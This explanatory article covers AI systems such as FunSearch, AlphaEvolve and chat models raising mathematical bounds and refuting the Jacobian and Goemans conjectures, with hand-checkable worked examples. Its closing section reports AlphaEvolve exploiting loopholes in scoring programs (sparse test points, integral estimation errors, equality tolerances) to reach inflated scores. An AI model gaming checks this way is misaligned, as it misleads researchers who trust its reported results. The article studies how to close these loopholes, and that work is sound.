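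FunSearch raised the lower bound on the capacity from 2.2180 to 2.2202, the largest increase in 20 years. The best upper bound is about 2.756, so the increase closed less than half a percent of the gap. Mathematicians don't agree on where in that gap the true value lies. Tyrrell had calculated that this method, applied to these six-dimensional sets, could never give a lower bound above about 2.233, however good the admissible sets were.

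### Do the records still stand?

The bound of 2.2202 is no longer the record, although it's not entirely clear when it was beaten. *Past and future of the cap set problem* (2024), a survey, credits Eric Naslund with 2.2208. *X-evolve* (2025), which also used a language model, reached 2.2203 with an incomplete admissible set of 1,270,863 words and called this a new lower bound. *Beating Product Constructions for Linear Equations Over Finite Fields* (Hametner and Tyrrell, June 2026) still gave 2.2203 as the record. If the survey's figure is correct, X-evolve's bound was never the record.

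This is now mostly a question of credit, because later results have improved on FunSearch's bound. Naslund announced a bound of 2.22175 in September 2026, and in November *A Constructive Lower Bound for the Growth Constant of Ternary Cap Sets* (Lu, 2026) raised it to 2.2292. Lu's increase is more than three times as large as FunSearch's improvement over Tyrrell. Lu's proof ends with a finite calculation in exact whole numbers, which anyone can repeat with a short script. But the argument connecting that calculation to cap sets is much longer than the reduction theorem behind FunSearch's bound, so a reader has more to verify by hand.

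The 512-point set still appears to be the largest known in eight dimensions, and Lu's construction depends on it. Lu deletes one coordinate from every point, which makes some pairs of points coincide. The new construction starts from the 160 seven-dimensional points where this happens. The set therefore eventually helped raise the capacity bound, although simply combining copies of it gives only 2.1810.

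No single cap set can determine the capacity in that way. The editorial introduction to Tyrrell's *New lower bounds for cap sets* (2023) suggested that any finite example could be improved on in some higher dimension, and Hametner and Tyrrell have now proved it. Given a cap set of s points in n dimensions, they use single-zero words of length r to build one with r × s²ʳ⁻² points in 2nr dimensions. Combining copies of the original set would give s²ʳ points in the same number of dimensions, so the new set is larger whenever r is greater than s². Applying the method to the record of 2.2203 would change nothing before the 452nd decimal place.

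## Which bounds have AlphaEvolve and later systems improved?

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch. Mathematicians have used it to improve bounds in geometry, analysis and combinatorics, mostly by small amounts. Later systems have beaten several of these records. In 2026 one researcher set two records in graph theory using only the ordinary ChatGPT website.

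### Programs that search

AlphaEvolve runs the same kind of loop as FunSearch. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, list the main differences:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Code the model changes | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Time to score one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, on many processors at once |
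| Model samples | Millions | Thousands |
| Language models | Small, with no benefit from larger ones | Stronger models give better results |
| Prompt | Earlier programs only | Also instructions, literature and test results |

The first version of AlphaEvolve used two Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for speed and Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ideas. The model usually returns a list of edits, each containing existing code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve runs new programs on small, easy tests first, and only the promising ones go on to tests that need more computation.

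FunSearch's programs built a cap set directly, so each call to the language model produced one construction. A call is slow and expensive, while an ordinary processor can often score millions of candidates in the same time. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and colleagues (2025) therefore mostly used AlphaEvolve in what they call *search mode*, where the model writes a program that searches for good constructions. The program receives the best construction so far and has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on it. Its score is the score of the best construction it finds.

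Programs that explore widely tend to do well early in a run, while those that make fine adjustments do well near the end. Several programs in succession often produce the final object, which makes the search harder to interpret than FunSearch's priority function.

AlphaEvolve also has a *generalizer mode*, in which the model writes a single program that handles every size of a problem and the evaluator averages its scores over many sizes. People can sometimes learn more from such a program than from its score. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* describes five mathematicians who wanted large values of a quantity that measures the complexity of certain networks of card shuffles. AlphaEvolve produced about 50 lines of Python. One of the five, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed that the program shrank to about five lines when the number of cards was a power of two. By studying this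 short version, they found that the networks contained high-dimensional cubes, which nobody had been looking for.

### 593 spheres in eleven dimensions

The *kissing number* in n dimensions is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In two dimensions it is 6, the number of equal coins that fit around another on a flat table. In 1694 Isaac Newton and David Gregory discussed whether the number in three dimensions was 12 or 13, and mathematicians took more than two centuries to prove that it is 12. They know the exact value only in dimensions 1, 2, 3, 4, 8 and 24, according to *Large-Scale Autonomous Discovery of Kissing Number Constructions* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026).

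Each touching sphere lies in some direction from the center, and two of these spheres do not overlap if and only if their directions are at least 60 degrees apart. A list of vectors can therefore serve as a witness. The list can be checked without calculating angles, because it is valid if the longest vector is no longer than the shortest distance between any two tips. Any two vectors then form a triangle whose longest side is the gap between their tips. The angle at the center is opposite that side, so it is the largest of the three and must be at least 60 degrees.

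For example, twelve vectors in three dimensions have one coordinate equal to 0 and the other two equal to 1 or −1, such as (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1). Each has squared length 2, and the squared distance between any two is at least 2. This proves that the kissing number in three dimensions is at least 12.

In eleven dimensions, the record stood at 582 for about 40 years. Mikhail Ganzhinov of Aalto University then raised it to 592 without AI, and AlphaEvolve raised it to 593. During the search, the evaluator placed 593 spheres around the center and added up how far they overlapped. Ordinary computer arithmetic rounds, so this total may never reach exactly zero even when a valid arrangement exists. Georgiev and colleagues explain that if the total was below about 10⁻²⁰, they could use a short mathematical argument to turn the approximate arrangement into an exact one.

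The published witness is a list of 593 vectors with integer coordinates. A program checks it with the test above, comparing the length of the longest vector with the distance between each of the 175,528 pairs. Squared lengths and distances are also integers, so the check needs no rounding.

The best upper bound in the study was 868, so arrangements with many more spheres had not been ruled out. The improvement came from EinsteinArena, a website that opened in March 2026, where different people's AI agents work on the same problems and can see and discuss one another's best solutions. *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents first found 594 spheres with overlaps of around 10⁻⁵⁰, which was still not a valid arrangement. One agent then noticed that most of the vectors' inner products, numbers that determine the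 angles between them, were very close to simple whole numbers such as −2, 0 and 1. Rounding them to these numbers produced an exact arrangement.

The same method soon gave 600 spheres. The arrangements of 594 to 600 spheres all shared 496 vectors, which suggested more structure to use, and a search through a larger algebraic family reached 604. That was the highest figure Yang and colleagues gave for eleven dimensions when they recounted the recent records in September 2026.

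By May 2026 EinsteinArena's agents had beaten the earlier best scores on 11 of its 15 problems, all taken from AlphaEvolve's list. Some of the gains were tiny, such as a change in the seventh decimal place of the score for packing 21 circles into a rectangle. Bianchi and colleagues describe all eleven results as better than any previous human or AI solution, but also say that people already had substantially better solutions to one of the problems, on the prime number theorem. Another system has since beaten a different one of the eleven results.

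Records for kissing numbers in higher dimensions have also changed quickly. Yang and colleagues used an autonomous AI system, Qiushi Engine, to raise the lower bounds for nineteen different dimensions. They added one sphere each in dimensions 25 and 27, and 7,552 spheres in dimension 39. In dimension 38, they raised the bound from 591,612 to 591,900 in September 2026. Two months later, Lin (2026), in *New lower bounds for kissing numbers in dimensions 32–35 and 37–39*, raised it to 605,322.

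An AI agent wrote the search code, verification program and manuscript for *Improved lower bounds for the kissing number in dimensions 49 to 61* (2026). The human author proposed the approach, reviewed the results and checked the verification code and certificates.

### Matrix multiplication with 48 multiplications

Multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications of numbers, because each of the 16 entries in the answer is a sum of four products. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2-by-2 matrices that takes seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4-by-4 matrix can be split into four 2-by-2 blocks, so using his method on the blocks, and again to multiply each pair of blocks, takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications.

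Methods like this multiply sums of entries and let the unwanted terms cancel. Complex numbers give a smaller example. The product of a + bi and c + di has real part ac − bd and imaginary part ad + bc, which seems to need four multiplications. But three are enough:

p = ac, q = bd, r = (a + b)(c + d)

The real part is p − q, and the imaginary part is r − p − q. Expanding r into ac + ad + bc + bd and subtracting p and q shows that the identity holds for all values of a, b, c and d.

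AlphaEvolve found a recipe of this kind for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 products. Each product multiplies a weighted sum of entries from the first matrix by a weighted sum of entries from the second. The 16 entries of the answer are weighted sums of the 48 products, and the witness is the list of all these weights.

A checker expands the recipe and compares coefficients. Each of the 256 pairs of an entry from the first matrix and an entry from the second has a coefficient in each of the 16 entries of the answer, for a total of 4,096 coefficients. A particular 64 of these must equal 1, and the rest must equal 0. If they do, the recipe works for every pair of complex 4-by-4 matrices.

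The search used approximate numbers, but the evaluator rounded every weight to the nearest integer or half-integer before scoring a recipe. Novikov and colleagues also asked the model to write programs that favored such weights. The result is an exact identity.

AlphaEvolve's method is the first for complex matrices that uses fewer than 49 multiplications and works recursively, meaning that it can treat a large matrix as a 4-by-4 arrangement of smaller blocks. The previous best for such methods, 49, had stood for 56 years. An earlier AI system had found a method with 47, but only for arithmetic modulo 2, where the only numbers are 0 and 1. Other methods with fewer than 49 also existed, but they don't work recursively.

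The witness proves that 48 multiplications are enough, but it doesn't rule out a method with fewer. The minimum is unknown even for 3-by-3 matrices, where AlphaEvolve matched the best known method, which uses 23 multiplications. AlphaEvolve improved the record for 14 sizes in all. For example, it reduced the number of multiplications for a 3-by-4 matrix times a 4-by-7 matrix from 66 to 63.

### What happened on 67 problems

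The study by Georgiev and colleagues gives a better idea of how often the method works than individual records do, because it reports every problem they tried, including the failures. They chose 67 problems from the mathematical literature, some solved and some unsolved. Most were about finding upper and lower bounds on a number, and often an example could improve only one of the two.

Quanta Magazine gives this tally:

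| Result | Problems |
|---|---|
| Improved on the best known solution | 23 |
| Matched it | 36 |
| Fell short | 8 |

The improvements were small. The matches are harder to interpret, because for some problems the best known solution was already optimal and could not be improved. The choice of problems also favors the system, which works only on problems where a program can score the solutions.

The advantage was mostly speed. Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a co-author of the study, told Quanta that an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, but that the team got comparable results in a day or two without being experts in many of the fields. Setup may take much longer when users first have to work out exactly what to ask for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with AlphaEvolve, describes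 subject experts who spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid solutions.

Georgiev and colleagues also tested how the number of parallel threads and the choice of language model affected the search, using a problem about functions that is quick to score. With 20 threads instead of 2, the search beat the previous record much sooner but made more calls to the language model in total. They then compared an expensive model with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per unit of input and a thirtieth as much per unit of output. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but cost far less overall, and beating the record cost a few dollars in total.

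The cheap model did less well on harder problems. It failed to find the most elaborate constructions of Nikodym sets, a type of point set in finite geometry. But adding a cheaper model sometimes gave better results than using only the strongest one, perhaps because the weaker model's output was more varied.

Expert advice made a large difference. One problem asks for a *difference basis*, a set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n. The set {0, 1, 4, 6} works for n = 6:

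| Number | Difference |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 − 0 |
| 2 | 6 − 4 |
| 3 | 4 − 1 |
| 4 | 4 − 0 |
| 5 | 6 − 1 |
| 6 | 6 − 0 |

The goal is to minimize the square of the set's size divided by n. This example gives 16/6, or about 2.667. The previous record used 128 numbers to cover every whole number up to 6,166, which gives 2.6571. AlphaEvolve could not beat that record until Georgiev and colleagues supplied code for Singer difference sets, a classical construction. It used the code to reach 2.6390. No agent on EinsteinArena had beaten this by May 2026. The best lower bound in the study is 2.4345, so a better set may exist.

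Even a very small hint could help AlphaEvolve. In one experiment on Nikodym sets, the researchers told it how small a set was possible but not how to build one, and it immediately found better constructions. They concluded that the best results came from combining human expertise with the system's computing power.

They also found that AlphaEvolve works best when the score improves gradually as a candidate gets closer to a solution. In a problem about arranging cylinders so that they all touch, a score based on the distances between cylinders worked better than counting the touching pairs, because it also rewarded near misses. Such scores can have loopholes, and AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited them.

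The researchers think AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but that nobody had spent enough time looking for. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new ideas. They suggest labeling the problems it fails on "AlphaEvolve-hard" to help mathematicians judge their difficulty. But such a label could soon be out of date. AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres in eleven dimensions, and about a year later other AI agents reached 604.

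### Ramsey and Zarankiewicz numbers

For Ramsey numbers, Nagda and colleagues also had AlphaEvolve write search programs. These are the nine lower bounds they improved:

| Ramsey number | Old lower bound | New lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| R(3, 13) | 60 | 61 |
| R(3, 18) | 99 | 100 |
| R(4, 13) | 138 | 139 |
| R(4, 14) | 147 | 148 |
| R(4, 15) | 158 | 159 |
| R(4, 16) | 170 | 174 |
| R(4, 18) | 205 | 209 |
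| R(4, 19) | 213 | 219 |
| R(4, 20) | 234 | 237 |

The number of vertices in a valid graph increases only in whole steps, so by itself it is a poor measure of whether a program is getting closer to a record. Each program therefore also produces a second, larger graph, which may contain forbidden groups. The program's score includes a bonus of up to half a point, which is larger when the second graph has fewer of these groups.

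Many of the successful programs start from a *cyclic graph*. Its vertices are arranged in a circle, and two of them are joined when the number of steps between them is on a fixed list. The five people at the round table form such a graph, where the list contains only the number 1. For R(3, 13), the program first finds a large valid cyclic graph, then adds one vertex at a time and adjusts the connections to remove forbidden groups.

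A search program that worked for one Ramsey number generally did not work for another, even with a long running time, so AlphaEvolve had to produce a separate program for each. Nagda and colleagues also tested AlphaEvolve on every Ramsey number whose exact value is known, and it recovered the best possible lower bound each time. For R(3, 3) and R(3, 4), the language model output suitable graphs it had memorized.

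In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) adapted this approach to a related problem using OpenEvolve, an open-source program modeled on AlphaEvolve. The problem is to fit as many 1s as possible into a rectangular table of 0s and 1s so that no three rows and three columns have a 1 at all nine crossings. The largest possible number of 1s is a *Zarankiewicz number*.

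In three cases, they found the exact value. A construction can prove that a value is exact when it matches a known bound in the opposite direction. In a smaller version of the problem, a table of 0s and 1s has three rows and three columns, and no two rows and two columns may have a 1 at all four crossings. The rows 011, 101 and 110 contain six 1s. Any two of these rows both have a 1 in only one column, so the table is valid and the maximum number of 1s is at least 6.

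Now suppose a valid table had seven 1s. At least one row would be 111. The other two rows would contain four 1s between them, so one of them would have at least two. That row and the row 111 would form the forbidden pattern. A valid table with more than seven 1s is also impossible, because deleting some of them would leave a valid table with seven. The maximum is therefore 6, since the example has six 1s.

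The three results of Bhan and colleagues work in the same way, except that other researchers had already proved the upper bounds:

| Table | Known upper bound | 1s in the table found | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 by 21 | 116 | 116 | 116 |
| 11 by 22 | 121 | 121 | 121 |
| 12 by 22 | 132 | 132 | 132 |

A checker has to examine 219,450 combinations of three rows and three columns in the first table. Passing this check is enough to prove that the maximum is at least 116, but the claim that it is exactly 116 also relies on the earlier proof.

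Bhan and colleagues also give lower bounds for 41 other table sizes. As far as they know, these are the first explicit lower bounds published for those sizes. They also tried seven sizes whose exact value was already known and reached it in only four, so the method can miss the best table. Where a gap remains among the 41, the construction may be too small, the upper bound may be too high, or both. Each size cost about $15 to $30. Cheap models could design a basic program, but getting close to the upper bound took stronger ones.

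### Record graphs from an ordinary chat window

All these results came from specially built systems. Nagda and colleagues were unsure whether anyone could find such objects by prompting a language model directly. In *New lower bounds for the degree/diameter problem*, Mizuno (2026) describes a case where this worked, after about six days of conversation with GPT-5.5 Pro on the ChatGPT website.

Imagine a computer network in which each machine has at most 12 direct connections and any machine can reach any other in at most 5 steps. The *degree/diameter problem* asks how many machines such a network can have. Ryosuke Mizuno found larger graphs for two cases:

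| Connections per vertex | Maximum steps | Old record | New record | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | 29,621 | 34,992 | 193,261 |
| 16 | 5 | 132,496 | 147,456 | 867,857 |

The upper bound comes from counting the vertices within five steps of any starting vertex. The first step leads to at most 12 others, and at each later step, every newly reached vertex leads to at most 11 more. The graph therefore has at most 1 + 12 × (1 + 11 + 11² + 11³ + 11⁴) = 193,261 vertices. For two connections and two steps, the same count gives 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, and the round table with five people reaches it, so 5 is the exact maximum. Mizuno's graphs have far fewer vertices than their bounds allow, but much larger graphs may not exist, because in many cases no graph can reach the bound.

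A computer could check the smaller graph by starting at each of its 34,992 vertices and counting the steps to all the others. Mizuno's proof needs less work. It builds the graph from a base graph with 144 vertices, each joined to four others. Each vertex of the full graph consists of a vertex of the base graph and a string of five digits, each 0, 1 or 2. There are 3⁵ = 243 such strings, so the full graph has 144 × 243 = 34,992 vertices.

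Moving along a join in the small graph also changes the string in one of three ways. Each vertex therefore has 4 × 3 = 12 connections. Five moves along a fixed route in the small graph allow 3⁵ = 243 combinations of changes. If each combination leads to a different string, together they reach all 243 possible strings.

A short reduction theorem shows that the large graph has the required property if two finite checks succeed. The first confirms that, in the small graph, every vertex can be reached from every vertex, including itself, in exactly five steps without immediately turning back. The second confirms that the 243 outcomes are always different. The rules for changing strings depend only on four labels attached to the joins, so for each of the 4 × 3⁴ = 324 label sequences, the checker tests whether a 5-by-5 matrix is invertible. The record for 16 connections uses the same small graph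 with four possible values for each digit.

Mizuno did not suggest any part of this construction in the conversation. Most of the first 21 exchanges produced ideas that didn't work. Mizuno then asked for a new principle and a mathematical reason to expect it to work. The main idea appeared in the 23rd exchange, and the final construction in about the 50th. Mizuno can't rule out that ChatGPT also drew on earlier conversations in the same account, and a single success doesn't show how often this approach works.

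## How have AI models refuted conjectures with short counterexamples?

Searches that break records can also refute conjectures, because many conjectures amount to a claim that no object can pass a certain limit. In 2021 the mathematician Adam Zsolt Wagner refuted several conjectures in graph theory by training a neural network to build graphs and rewarding it for getting closer to violating a conjectured inequality. PatternBoost, a system Wagner and three colleagues introduced in 2024, refuted a 30-year-old conjecture about networks shaped like high-dimensional cubes. Like FunSearch, both methods relied on a score that measured how close failed attempts were to success.

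In July 2026 two general-purpose language models refuted well-known conjectures within three days of each other. A reader can check both counterexamples with pencil and paper.

### The Jacobian conjecture

A *polynomial map* turns a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. One example sends (x, y) to (x, y + x²), so (3, 1) goes to (3, 10). Its inverse sends (x, y) to (x, y − x²) and is also a polynomial map.

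A map's *Jacobian determinant* measures how much the map stretches or shrinks a tiny region around each point. If the determinant is not zero at a point, the map is reversible near that point, meaning that it sends different points there to different places. In the example above, the determinant is 1 everywhere. The Jacobian conjecture was that every polynomial map whose determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere has a polynomial inverse.

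In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, Tao (2026) rephrases the conjecture as the claim that a polynomial map that is reversible near every point is reversible overall. The claim is false for some other kinds of map. One example is the view straight down onto a spiral parking ramp, where two cars close together appear in different places but two cars exactly one floor apart appear in the same place.

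Ludwig Kraus proposed the two-dimensional version of the Jacobian conjecture in 1884, and Ott-Heinrich Keller extended it to any number of dimensions in 1939. Several mathematicians, including Beniamino Segre and Wolfgang Gröbner, thought they had proved it, but SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* reports that every such proof contained a subtle error.

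Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable 5 after his friend and fellow mathematician Akhil Mathew asked about the problem. He posted it on X on July 19 or 20, 2026, depending on the time zone. In Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, the mathematician Abhishek Saha calls the conjecture probably the biggest so far in which AI has played a significant role, although an OpenAI model had helped settle an 80-year-old problem of Erdős's in May.

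The map sends (x, y, z) to a point with these three coordinates:

- First: (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- Second: y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- Third: 2x − 3x²y − x³z

It refutes the conjecture if it sends two different points to the same place and its determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere.

### Checking the map by hand

The first check needs only fractions. If x and y are both 0, the map sends (x, y, z) to (z, 0, 0), so (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). Now take the point (1, −3/2, 13/2). Here xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2, and y² is 9/4:

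| Coordinate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First | (−1/8)(13/2) + (9/4)(−1/2)(−1/2) = −13/16 + 9/16 | −1/4 |
| Second | −3/2 + 3(1/4)(13/2) + 3(9/4)(−1/2) = −12/8 + 39/8 − 27/8 | 0 |
| Third | 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 | 0 |

Both points go to (−1/4, 0, 0). An inverse would have to send that point back to two different places, so the map has no inverse of any kind. A third point, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), goes there too, because changing the signs of both x and y leaves the first coordinate of the output unchanged and reverses the signs of the other two, which are zero here.

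The second check is that the determinant equals −2 everywhere. The determinant is a polynomial in x, y and z, so a computer algebra program such as Mathematica can check all of the infinitely many points at once by multiplying it out and confirming that every term except −2 cancels. The blog post *Jacobian conjecture solution* verifies the counterexample with a short piece of Mathematica code.

It is also possible to do this by hand. The determinant comes from a table of nine rates of change, one for each combination of an output coordinate and an input variable. When x is 0, the table is fairly simple:

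| | As x changes | As y changes | As z changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 3yz + 7y³ | 8y | 1 |
| Second coordinate | 3z + 12y² | 1 | 0 |
| Third coordinate | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A 3 × 3 determinant adds and subtracts products of three entries, with one entry from each row and each column. Here only the product 1 × 1 × 2 has no zero in it, and it is subtracted, so the determinant is −2 for all values of y and z.

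The calculation is longer when x is not 0, but the usual row and column operations reduce the determinant to

2(R + 1)(R − 1) − 2R² = −2

where R stands for 3x²z(1 + xy)² + 9x³y³ + 12x²y² − xy − 3. The value of R changes from point to point, but it always cancels.

### Which dimensions the map settles

*On the Density of Polynomial Mappings Satisfying the Jacobian Conjecture* (2026) extends the counterexample to every higher dimension by adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged. Each extra coordinate multiplies the determinant by 1, so it is still −2. The map still sends the three points to the same point if their extra coordinates are all 0.

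Although a counterexample in two dimensions would give one in three, a three-dimensional counterexample doesn't settle the two-dimensional case, so Kraus's original version is still open. According to SciTechDaily, computations have confirmed it for polynomials up to degree 100. The conjecture is true in one dimension, because a polynomial whose slope is a nonzero constant is a straight line, which can be reversed.

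### Confirmation overnight

Other mathematicians confirmed the counterexample within hours. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Roytburg that someone had already checked it in Lean by the time he woke up the next morning (*Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*, 2026). An infinite family of further counterexamples appeared on July 20 (Gao, *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two*, 2026).

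There is also a formal proof in Isabelle, a proof checker developed separately from Lean. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) define polynomials and their derivatives, then prove that the determinant is −2 and that the three points are different but the map sends them to the same point. They also prove that the map has no polynomial inverse and extend the result to every higher dimension. The archive's page for the proof is dated July 20. Ramos and colleagues used AI to help write the proof, but Isabelle checked the final definitions, statements and proofs.

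### Three deliveries on nine links

On July 22 Dmitry Rybin, a co-founder of the AI company Autokernel, announced that GPT-5.6 Pro had refuted a conjecture about transport networks. In such a network, a warehouse might send one delivery to each of several customers over one-way links. A plan that can split each delivery between routes is easier to calculate, but in practice each delivery may have to stay in one piece.

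Yefim Dinitz, Naveen Garg and Michel Goemans proved in 1999 that a planner can always replace a split plan with an unsplit one without increasing the load on any link by more than the size of the largest delivery. Goemans then conjectured that this was possible without increasing the total cost either. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Goemans's Unsplittable-Flow Conjecture*, describe Rybin's counterexample in full. It has a warehouse s, three junctions u, v and w, and three customers:

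| Customer | Units needed | Paid route | Cost per unit | Free route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | s → 1 | 2 | s → u → v → 1 |
| 2 | 10 | s → 2 | 3 | s → u → v → w → 2 |
| 3 | 15 | s → u → 3 | 2 | s → u → v → w → 3 |

The split plan sends 10, 6 and 10 units along the paid routes and the remaining 5, 4 and 5 along the free ones. It costs 10 × 2 + 6 × 3 + 10 × 2 = 58.

The largest delivery is 15 units, so an unsplit plan may exceed the split plan's load on each link by up to 15 units. In the split plan, the link from s to u carries 24 units, since both of customer 3's routes use it. The link from u to v carries 14 and the one from v to w carries 9. Their limits are therefore 39, 29 and 24. The other six links cannot exceed their limits, because each serves only one customer and no delivery is larger than 15.

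Sending any whole delivery by its paid route costs 30. There are two choices for each of the three deliveries, which makes eight unsplit plans:

| Customers served by free routes | Cost | Links over their limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | None |
| 1 | 60 | None |
| 2 | 60 | None |
| 3 | 60 | None |
| 1 and 2 | 30 | s → u carries 40 |
| 1 and 3 | 30 | u → v carries 30 |
| 2 and 3 | 30 | v → w carries 25 |
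| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | All three of these links |

Every plan that costs less than 60 overloads a link, in some cases by a single unit, so the cheapest permitted plan costs 60. This is more than 58, so the conjecture is false.

The claim that no permitted plan costs 58 or less covers only eight cases, so a checker can test them all. The list of routes must be correct, because if the network contained a seventh route, a cheaper plan might use it. *Independence-System Realisations in Single-Source Unsplittable Flow* (2026) therefore uses a program that finds the six routes from the list of links before testing the eight plans. Ramos and colleagues also verified this counterexample in Isabelle. Their proof, *A Formal Counterexample to the Cost-Preserving Single-Source Unsplittable Flow Conjecture* (2026), shows that each customer has exactly two routes.

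### How many attempts failed?

Rybin shared his conversation with the model, so part of how it worked on the network problem is public. He wrote four prompts totaling fewer than 60 words. The first asked for a structured counterexample, and the others mostly told the model to keep going. One read, "Please continue research and find a complete unconditional counterexample." The model worked for about 53, 89, 94 and 88 minutes in the four rounds, or nearly five and a half hours in total.

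In the first round, according to Ge and colleagues, the model designed small pieces of network that each created a conflict between a few routes, then tried to join them. Joining them created new routes made from parts of the old ones, and the apparent counterexamples disappeared once the model took these into account. It reported testing 7,248 small networks and 378 larger random ones without success. The next two rounds also failed, but the failures led to some partial results, such as a proof that the deliveries in a counterexample cannot all be the same size. The model produced the seven-node network in the fourth round, and the public record does not show how it did so.

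Rybin had also spent many weeks thinking about the problem, as he wrote in a post quoted by HuffPost Greece's *Το ChatGPT κατέρριψε μαθηματική εικασία 30 ετών*.

Much less is known about the Jacobian search. Soon after the announcement, SonOfLilit noted in a forum post, *How to Get a Fable CoT for the Jacobian Conjecture Refutation*, that many people had asked for a record of the model's reasoning but nobody had published one. SonOfLilit tried to reconstruct a path to the answer by having one copy of Fable turn the known result into hints for another. A successful reconstruction may show how someone could find the map, but not how many attempts Alpöge and Fable made.

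Even a complete record of both searches wouldn't give a success rate, because people are much more likely to announce a refutation than a conversation that didn't produce one. Human searches often fail too. Quanta Magazine (2024) describes three mathematicians who failed many times before they refuted the bunkbed conjecture. It adds that mathematicians put much of their effort into proving conjectures and that trying to refute them is lonelier work. If so, some short counterexamples may have been missed partly because few people were looking for them.

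### Could a blind search have found them?

Tao thinks a brute-force search was very unlikely to find the Jacobian map. Its three coordinates are polynomials of degree up to seven in three variables, so the determinant could have had degree 18, and 1,329 coefficients had to vanish to make it constant. Three such polynomials have only 360 coefficients to adjust, 120 each. Mathematicians have since found a geometric reason why the 1,329 coefficients vanish.

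For the network problem, Ge and colleagues estimate that even with the right network and costs only on the three paid links, about one in 1.2 million choices of the remaining numbers gives a counterexample. A computer search is still practical at those odds because each choice requires testing only eight plans. Choosing the network was probably harder. Seven nodes in a fixed order allow about two million sets of forward links, and the searcher didn't know whether any network of any size would work.

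Ge and colleagues then explained why this counterexample works. Any two free routes together overload a link, so an unsplit plan can send at most one delivery free. The split plan sends a third of the first delivery, two fifths of the second and a third of the last along free routes, which adds up to 16/15, slightly more than one delivery. Each delivery costs 30 by its paid route, so the split plan saves 32 of the possible 90, while an unsplit plan saves at most 30. Ge and colleagues also prove that if any of the three paid links is missing, no choice of numbers gives a counterexample.

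Ge and colleagues gave this theory to GPT-5.6 Pro and asked for a counterexample on a genuinely different network. The first answer was valid, but it only extended Rybin's network with a fourth customer. After they spelled out what "different" meant, the model found a new nine-node network in about 50 minutes. In a later experiment, it added paid links to many different tree-shaped networks and found counterexamples from 94 tree shapes. Ge and colleagues suspect that a person with the same theory could have found a counterexample fairly quickly, but they developed the theory only after Rybin's example had shown that a counterexample existed.

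## What can a passed check hide?

The checks on the Jacobian map and the seven-node network cover every case. Other problems involve areas, integrals or distances, which a computer usually calculates only approximately, so a checker can accept an object that doesn't have the required property. Even a correct checker tests only certain properties. It can confirm that a packing is valid, but not that it is new or was hard to find.

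### Conditions tested at only some points

In their study of 67 problems, Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon", in which AlphaEvolve exploited a loophole in the scoring program instead of solving the problem. This can happen without any intention to cheat, because the search keeps whatever scores well and a flaw in the checker may be the easiest route to a high score.

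One kind of loophole appears when a condition must hold everywhere but the checker tests it only at selected points. Suppose a function must never be negative between 0 and 1, and the checker tests it at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The function (x − 0.32)(x − 0.38) passes all eleven tests. Its lowest value at these points is 0.0016, at 0.3 and 0.4, but at 0.35 it is −0.0009. More test points would catch this function, but a long search may find another that dips below zero between the new points.

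Something similar happened on the first problem that Georgiev and colleagues tried, which involves integrals of a function multiplied by a shifted copy of itself. A computer estimated these integrals from the function's values at a limited number of points. AlphaEvolve always ended up proposing a highly irregular function that exploited the errors in these estimates, and its scores were impossibly high. The mistake was easy to notice because a theorem rules out any score above 0.411. On a problem without such a theorem, a slightly inflated score could pass for a new record. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed number of intervals. The integrals then become finite sums, so there are no estimation errors to exploit.

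A second case involves a conjecture of Erdős's about convex polygons. A counterexample would be a convex polygon in which every vertex has four other vertices at the same distance from it. The first checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to high precision, and AlphaEvolve placed many of the vertices so close together that the checker counted their different distances as equal. The team then divided the error in the score by the square of the shortest side, so that crowding the vertices together made the score worse. After that, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex had three others at the same distance, but never four.

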